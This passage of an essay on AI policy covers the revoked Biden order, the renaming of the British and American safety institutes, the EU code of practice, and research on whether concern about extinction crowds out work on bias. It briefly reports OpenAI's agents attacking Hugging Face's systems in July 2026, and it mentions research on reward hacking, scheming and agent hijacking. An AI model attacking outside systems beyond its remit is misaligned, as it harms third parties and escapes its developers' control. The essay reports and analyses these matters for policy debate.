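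Her list is a good answer to the claim that everything except weapons is partisan, since plenty of Republicans want to stop fraud against pensioners. But she left out the racial make-up of generated images, which people had just been fighting about.

### Trump revokes the order

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. His administration justified the decision on economic grounds, saying Biden had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

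Three days later, Trump signed his own order, which directed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The review made no exception for actions concerning weapons or loss of control.

Some of Trump's supporters treated the two halves of Biden's order as one. A columnist in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, urged Trump to ban the order's equity, climate, "algorithmic justice" and "AI safety" goals, along with the related audits and non-profits, and said this would stop new censorship tools from being created. The attendee at the advisory committee had feared almost exactly this. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, said a Democratic administration would be promoting "DEI values through AI" and that this was in Biden's order, according to Rude Vulture, an entertainment site that reported on a podcast.

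Sacks was partly right. Biden made equity one of the order's principles and asked agencies to enforce discrimination law where AI was involved, but he did not tell companies which values a chatbot should express. Sacks also did not mention that the order's strictest demands were about weapons and loss of control.

### Britain's institute drops bias

Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to the trade publication eWeek, its stated goal at the time was to "explore all the risks". The launch announcement covered risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity's complete loss of control over AI.

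On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

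In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle told UK Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". This claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's launch announcement, although it may be true of how the staff spent most of their time. The results the institute published for five language models in May 2024 covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous action and resistance to jailbreaks.

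Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disputed that nothing had changed. He told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government had promised to deal with a range of harms through the institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would now do so.

Kyle answered that his department handled bias elsewhere. The copy of his statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) names the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems. The government had launched the competition in 2023 with up to £400,000, and had started the taskforce that became the institute with £100 million. Only part of the £100 million would have gone to bias, so the difference between the two sums doesn't measure the cut. But a grant competition of that size could not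 replace a standing team of researchers who test the newest models.

The institute kept working on some content harms. The announcement that excluded bias also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI. Content harms that nearly everyone wants the police to deal with therefore stayed in the institute's remit, while the government dropped the more disputed ones.

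The institute is a testing laboratory and had never had power over what anyone could say, so "freedom of speech" is an odd entry in a list of things it will not do. The phrase makes more sense as a reply to the charge that AI safety is a form of censorship, though this is an inference from the wording. Kyle gave a different official explanation in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025), where he wrote that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it.

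### America's institute becomes a centre for innovation

The United States also had an AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. Its mandate, by Albergotti's account, ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

Lutnick complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example of censorship by the institute. The statement kept a large role for national security. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries,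 and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that the institute would continue its core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. Both views have merit, since the tests MacKenzie cared about survived, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported, but an office that must promote an industry has less reason to publish bad news about it.

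A strict reading of "demonstrable" would also leave out the gravest risk, that a future system would escape human control, because in 2025 nobody could demonstrate it. A tester can demonstrate that a model answers questions about toxins, though. Loss of control became easier to call demonstrable after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### The order against "woke AI"

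On 23 July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls these principles truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

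Gemini's pictures were still influential. The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings. The second is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but would do so for other races. The third is another model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse (Federal Register, 2025). That example could help people who think content rules have displaced concern about catastrophe, but Trump's officials used it to argue about ideology.

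The order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". The phrase "existential threat" is also used for catastrophic risks, but here it means only that the AI would be unreliable.

The order is a content policy, although its supporters presented it as the end of political interference. It sets out what kind of answers companies' chatbots should give if the companies want federal contracts. It covers only what the government buys, and its text says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Biden's order had no equivalent rule about a chatbot's opinions.

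In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the administration treated bias and catastrophic risk differently. It told NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for government tests of national security risks in the most advanced models, screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, and research on how to understand and control AI systems. The officials who objected most to bias work evidently distinguished it from work on weapons when they wrote policy.

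### What was lost

When the 2023 executive order was revoked, the largest loss for work on catastrophic risk was the duty to report. For more than sixteen months afterward, no presidential order gave the federal government a specific role in checking advanced models before release, though testing continued under voluntary agreements.

Then the administration partly reversed course. In 2026 officials considered a formal government review of new models, possibly similar to Britain's, according to a news report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is narrower than what Biden had required. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), called it the first of Trump's AI orders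 to have the government assess the security capabilities of advanced systems in advance.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Who sets the threshold | Department of Commerce | Director of the National Security Agency |
| What developers provide | Security measures and red-team results | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
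| Dangers named | Biological weapons, hacking, influence over events, self-copying | Hacking |
| Compulsory | Yes | No |
| Bias | A separate section on civil rights | Not mentioned |

One advantage of Trump's version is that officials who can use a model for a month may learn more than officials who receive a company's own report. But developers can decline to take part, and the order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. It gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role. Aguirre, who had asked for more precise language in 2024, called the order an important step but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)).

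Judging by their published work, the institutes' approach to catastrophic risk seems to have changed less than their names. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological, hacking and software skills. After the renamings, British researchers rebuilt Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking and tested GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised attacks. Both projects concern loss of control, which the renaming announcement had not mentioned. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and described its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI".

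CAISI's best-known report of 2025 was on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It found that they were easier to jailbreak and to hijack as agents than American models, and that they repeated Chinese government narratives about four times as often. The last finding is about political bias in what the models say. The centre had stopped treating discrimination as part of its work, but it still measured chatbot content that served a foreign government.

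Work on discrimination therefore lost more government support than work on catastrophe. In Britain it lost its place in the best-funded public body for testing AI, and the American government removed it from official guidance. If the wider label was meant to capture the resources of people worried about extinction, as Yudkowsky suspected, it failed.

An office can keep the same list of tasks but do them worse after its experts leave, and none of these documents would show that. In February 2025, as NIST prepared for layoffs, Meyer (2025) quoted Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, saying that no other group in the federal government matched the institute's technical skill.

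### Whether the shared label caused it

The timing in both countries fits Krueger's remark in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* about rebranding as "AI security", but both governments also had other reasons for renaming their institutes.

Britain's new Labour government, elected in July 2024, wanted economic growth above all. The announcement renaming the institute had "Unleash growth" in its title and also presented an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services. That same week, the government declined to sign a pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* interpreted the two decisions as a sign that Britain would follow the United States towards lighter regulation. The government could have made both decisions for these reasons without confusing bias with bioweapons.

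In the United States, industrial policy probably mattered more than the label, and the June 2026 order is good evidence for this. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives, and said he disliked "certain aspects" (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the US medicines regulator, but according to Tech Policy Press both the May draft and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing. Bias was not at issue this time, and industry still resisted government checks on dangerous models. It would presumably have resisted Biden's reporting duty even if his order had not mentioned equity.

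The grouping may still have done damage in another way, because Biden put weapons and civil rights in a single order that Trump could revoke with one signature. If Biden had issued two orders, Trump would have needed to revoke the one on weapons separately and give a reason, and "Radical Leftwing Ideas" would have been a poor one. He might have revoked it anyway, citing the burden on companies. But this harm came from using a single order, and two orders that both used the words "AI safety" would have avoided it.

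The hostility did not last, though the prediction had also implied that it would. In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reported growing interest in AI safety on both the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders had brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for cooperation on it, and the Trump administration was considering its own order. More capable models probably did more to revive the subject than any change of name, since officials could now see their effects on computer security.

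### Europe's list of systemic risks

The European Union separated the subjects without pressure from a backlash. Developers can voluntarily use its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

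Developers who sign that chapter must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model helps people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model is used to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

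Three of these closely match the examples in Biden's definition of a dual-use model. The fourth is partly about content, but it concerns strategic persuasion of many people, so a slur or a crude joke would not qualify. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination on a huge scale could in principle come under the chapter.

Other rules deal with most content harms. Under the AI Act, developers of systems for hiring, lending or policing will have to examine their training data for bias, and people who publish deepfakes will have to disclose that the content is artificial. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on illegal material, such as hate speech, when someone reports it. None of these rules prohibits a chatbot from being merely rude, so the company that sells it can decide what to do about the rudeness.

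The code has separate chapters, so a company can sign one without the others. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that the rest of the code, especially the part on copyright, would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act.

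## The 2023 pause letter: whether one concern crowds out the other

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March 2023, the month OpenAI launched GPT-4. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it has since collected 31,810 signatures. Some of the researchers it cited in support rejected it within days because they thought warnings about out-of-control AI would distract the public from harms that AI companies were already causing.

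Some people who fear extinction make a similar complaint about work on bias and offensive content. Both complaints assume that one concern takes attention, money or people from the other. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption.

### The letter and the reply

The letter asks whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. It calls for outside experts to audit the laboratories' safety measures, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies will not pause.

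A footnote in the letter lists research on the risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It also includes *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which suggests ways present-day systems could affect existential risks from other sources. The letter's writers were evidently trying to connect the two concerns.

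Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied on 31 March in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group that Gebru founded. They agreed that watermarks should help people tell synthetic media from real media, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the decisions. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points, and that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. They listed three:

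- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few;
- synthetic media reproduces oppression and endangers the supply of information;
- power is gathering in a few hands, which makes inequality worse.

It is too strong to say that the letter addresses none of these harms. It raises concerns about propaganda and jobs, and it calls for watermarks, liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to cope with disruption to democracy. It does not mention exploited workers or stolen data, so that part of the criticism is fair. Only the second item on the critics' list overlaps much with content harms, which shows that these critics were not mainly concerned with keeping chatbots polite.

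Mitchell told a reporter that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk signed the letter.

### Distraction in both directions

Others soon made the same complaint. That June, a Nature editorial told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, also quotes a Washington Post piece that called extinction by AI a purely hypothetical risk.

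People on the other side have been dismissive too. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

Häggström expected the AI ethics and AI safety camps to tell each other to be quiet about equally often, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says the AI safety people he talks to almost never object to work on bias, only to the demand that they stop talking about extinction. He sides with them, so his impression calls for some caution, but it fits the complaint about safetywashing. Critics of safetywashing usually have no objection to content work, but want researchers to stop calling it "safety". A study of whether talk of extinction hides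 present harms therefore doesn't settle whether a shared label dilutes work on extinction.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the picture of two camps a caricature in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. In it, "Ethics" cares about social harms, blames society for them and thinks AI is overhyped. "Alignment" cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype. Ethics accuses Alignment of being a privileged, uniform group that neglects harm to minorities. Alignment accuses Ethics of answering arguments with insults, and worries that fixing only present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

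Experts' opinions are more mixed than a split into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each picked the three risks out of 24 that worried them most over the next five years. If the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of the experts (3/24) would have picked each risk. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). These three risks would not all belong to either camp.

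### Whom the extinction narrative helps

Bristow and colleagues also argue that talk of extinction is valuable to technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It also gives executives influence over regulation, which they can use to seek burdensome rules that keep out smaller competitors. A company can also appear to welcome regulation of a future superintelligence while avoiding questions about copyright, surveillance and pay. Academics may therefore promote corporate interests without intending to.

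This charge is the reverse of reputation laundering, since the company is accused of using catastrophic risk to cover up present harm. It needs the same kinds of evidence. Bristow and colleagues give good reasons to think a company *could* gain from this, but they do not identify an official who dropped a rule against discrimination because of a warning about extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion, then questions the premises. Critics say that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and faster development then increased fear of existential risk. Companies also show plenty of concern about immediate harms that affect their brand, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-4 with a headline figure on disallowed content.

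The same paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems, and openly plays down current harms. Tegmark's remark nearly meets the third condition.

Bristow and colleagues think the two sides of the quarrel may differ mainly in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. Someone who considers it almost impossible will see money spent on preventing it as wasted, while someone who gives it a 10% chance will think the world spends far too little.

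The 2023 reply called the powerful digital minds "imaginary". That word has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although those agents were far from superintelligent. The reply's claim that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" has held up better. OpenAI has to answer for the attack because its agents can't be held accountable.

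### Public attention

Häggström divides a total amount of attention between AI safety and AI ethics. If the total is fixed, every gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But news about extinction may also interest people in the dangers of AI generally, which would raise the total.

Suppose A is 40 and B is 60, and A then rises to 60. If C stays at 100, B falls to 40. If C rises to 130, B rises to 70.

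He describes two early studies, both from 2023. Grunewald examined several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics and found signs of a substantial increase over the rest of the year after that spring's open letters. Other events, such as the release of GPT-4, could explain the rise. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems.

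In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the question with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

Participants in the three main groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject matter would differ between groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome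 was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

As expected, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, which would be negative if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

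| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

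The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and some differences will look large by chance. Only one of the seven changes is negative. Its adjusted p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the decrease did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

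This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about bias. It is weaker evidence about months of news coverage, or about institutions, which have to choose between dangers in a way that participants rating them do not. A minister, for example, may have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, overstates the evidence by citing the study as simple proof that talk of extinction does not distract from immediate harms.

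Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about bias, while critics of the shared label claim the reverse. One group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks, but Hoes and Gilardi draw no conclusion about whether those readers became less worried about catastrophe.

Even that comparison would not test the effect of the label. To test it directly, researchers could show two groups the same report about a more polite chatbot, call the work "AI safety" for one group and "content moderation" for the other, and ask both how well protected they feel against a catastrophe.

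There is some reason to think that present harms get people concerned about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose organisations include advocacy groups, say that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They found more concern when messages were about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. But someone worried about her job may want retraining or unemployment pay, and neither would stop a dangerous model.

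### Research papers

In the newest count of research, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and count most research on bias as ethics.

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers accepted at the conferences rose from 34 to 1,282, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. The conferences nearly tripled in size over that period, so shares are more informative than counts. Safety rose from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%, and ethics from 4.6% to 6.0%. In Häggström's terms, C grew by enough for both A and B to rise. Ethicists have a stronger case that safety crowds out ethics at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where the share of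 ethics papers fell to 4.2% while safety grew.

Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics and that safety research leaves out harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety, eight mention race and none names a Black community. They acknowledge that this result comes partly from their definitions, so they also recorded the words each abstract uses for racial harm, regardless of how they had classified the paper. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race describe that harm in terms of safety. Some of the others found that tools for removing toxic language harm people who speak African American English, so a filter that makes a model less offensive to some people can be unjust to others.

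Of the 2,182 safety papers, 28 (1.3%) are mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That is the most striking figure for the dilution claim, but offensive content does not clearly fill the rest. The largest subject is interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, with 761 papers, followed by red-teaming with 422 and alignment training with 398. Some of the red-teaming and alignment training papers must deal with offensive output, but the count does not separate them.

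The 1.3% also understates the work on catastrophic risk. Each paper was assigned only one main subject, so a study of the internal signs of deception could count as interpretability. The count leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, so it misses system cards and most of what groups like METR publish. The labels are also imperfect. A second language model's labels matched the originals on 98% of the decisions about whether a paper belonged to either field, but on only 85% of those about whether the concern was central to the paper.

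Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

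Those three percentages are consistent if, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 are between two safety researchers, 36 are between two ethics researchers and 17 are between one of each. That breakdown has no third group, yet Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed. The calculation seems either to leave out these authors, who are the most likely to connect the fields, or to assign each of them to one side. The 83.1% figure may therefore overstate the real separation.

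Roytburg and Miller also say that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors appear in 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the way a few prolific authors connect any large group of researchers.

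If safety and ethics researchers seldom work together, the shared label has not merged them into one workforce, which is weak evidence against dilution. But co-authorship data cannot show where funders sent their money, or which subject a student would have chosen if the labels had been clearer.

Company research may be different, because the same employer pays for both kinds of work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers all 80 papers relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. That is between two and three a month for the three companies combined. The paper sorts them into nine approaches and considers what incentive companies had to pursue each one.

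They single out three neglected subjects: deliberately misaligned models built for study, risks from interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design, for example with a formal proof of safety. None of these does much to improve a chatbot that a company could sell next year. That supports Dai's suspicion that products shape the research, but it does not show that a broad label caused the neglect. A count of papers also leaves out the work of engineers who maintain content filters and never publish.

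Companies have kept the meaning of "safety" fairly narrow in their policies. Silva and Oduro report that developers' frameworks for dangerous-capability thresholds focus on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most of the frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, though Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions.

### Careers and money

The best-known account of a misdirected career is a comment under Scholl's original post. The commenter had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. They later came to think they had been trying to "do something which looks like contributing to AI safety", with only a weak idea of how the work would make AI safe. They were horrified to find that most of the people they spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making the same mistake.

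The comment compared this with plastic-straw bans, which let people feel they are helping the climate. The trainee's colleagues defended their work by pointing to indirect benefits, such as gaining skills or reaching influential positions. The trainee thought these benefits were real but wanted people to be very sceptical of work with unpromising direct effects.

Someone replied that indirect effects are often very large, and gave the example of a billionaire who was funding AI safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange. This was presumably Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The same person also made the better point that policy is a much larger part of the AI problem than straws are of the climate problem.

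The trainee's story is believable, and it describes a harm that counts of papers miss. But it is one person's testimony, and the trainee's impression of colleagues comes from conversations with people who might have explained themselves differently. The trainee also does not say that the work was about bias or offensive content. The story shows how someone can be drawn to work that resembles AI safety, which could also happen under a narrow label.

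Both fields have grown, but no study has measured whether more money or people would have gone to catastrophic risk if the labels had been separate. A foundation could test the effect of the label by advertising some grants for "AI safety" and otherwise identical ones for "preventing AI catastrophe", then comparing who applied and what they proposed. Comparing public institutes before and after they were renamed would be much less reliable, because governments changed their economic policies at the same time.

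### The case for a coalition

The pause letter and the reply have more in common than their tone suggests.

| Subject | The letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and other ways to trace its origin | The same, and people should always know when they are looking at it |
| Disclosure | More transparent AI systems | Companies should disclose their training data and model designs |
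| Responsibility | Liability for harm caused by AI | Builders should be accountable for what their products produce |
| Outside control | New regulators and independent audits | Regulation that protects people's rights and interests |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Nor academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money; those most affected should have a say |
| Further training | A pause of at least six months | No call for a pause |

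A single law could serve people with different reasons for wanting it. If companies had to disclose their training data, an illustrator could find out whether they had used her drawings, and a biologist could check the data for material on dangerous pathogens. An auditor with full access to a model could test whether it discriminates and whether it helps with weapons. Liability would give a company reason to prevent whichever kind of harm it was more likely to cause. Bristow and colleagues add that both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of the danger.

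The Future of Life Institute has tried to build such an alliance. In October 2023 it and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter asking for three American policies to address both current and future harms. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 opposes replacing people in ever more roles, a concern from the pause letter, and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, a concern from the reply.

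But a single demand can sometimes win more support than a broad list of concerns. The institute's September 2025 statement has one demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter, although publicity may account for much of the difference.

Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics to work more closely together. They propose tests that treat alignment as one property, so that a model would have to both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly to do well. A combined score could hide a failure on either test, as an overall grade can in the AI Safety Index. Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to hold joint tracks for the two fields. Their most promising proposal is for the fields to share methods. Ethics researchers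 could use interpretability to find the causes of bias, and safety researchers could learn from ethicists how to consult the people whose values a system is meant to follow.

Bristow and colleagues suggest that an institution can avoid arguments over priorities by giving different concerns to different teams. That would also make dilution easier to detect, because each team's budget and staff would be visible. They report that some ethicists would cooperate more readily if people worried about extinction admitted that talking about it benefits technology companies. This would be a small concession, since nobody would have to say that the danger is unreal.

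Some people on the ethics side also have reasons to keep a separate name for their work. Silva and Oduro warn against reading their results as an argument that AI safety should absorb research on race without changing its own terms. They want developers and regulators to answer to Black communities, and a line about bias in a safety framework would not achieve that. They and the people who fear extinction could ask for the same audits while keeping their own names, budgets and conferences.
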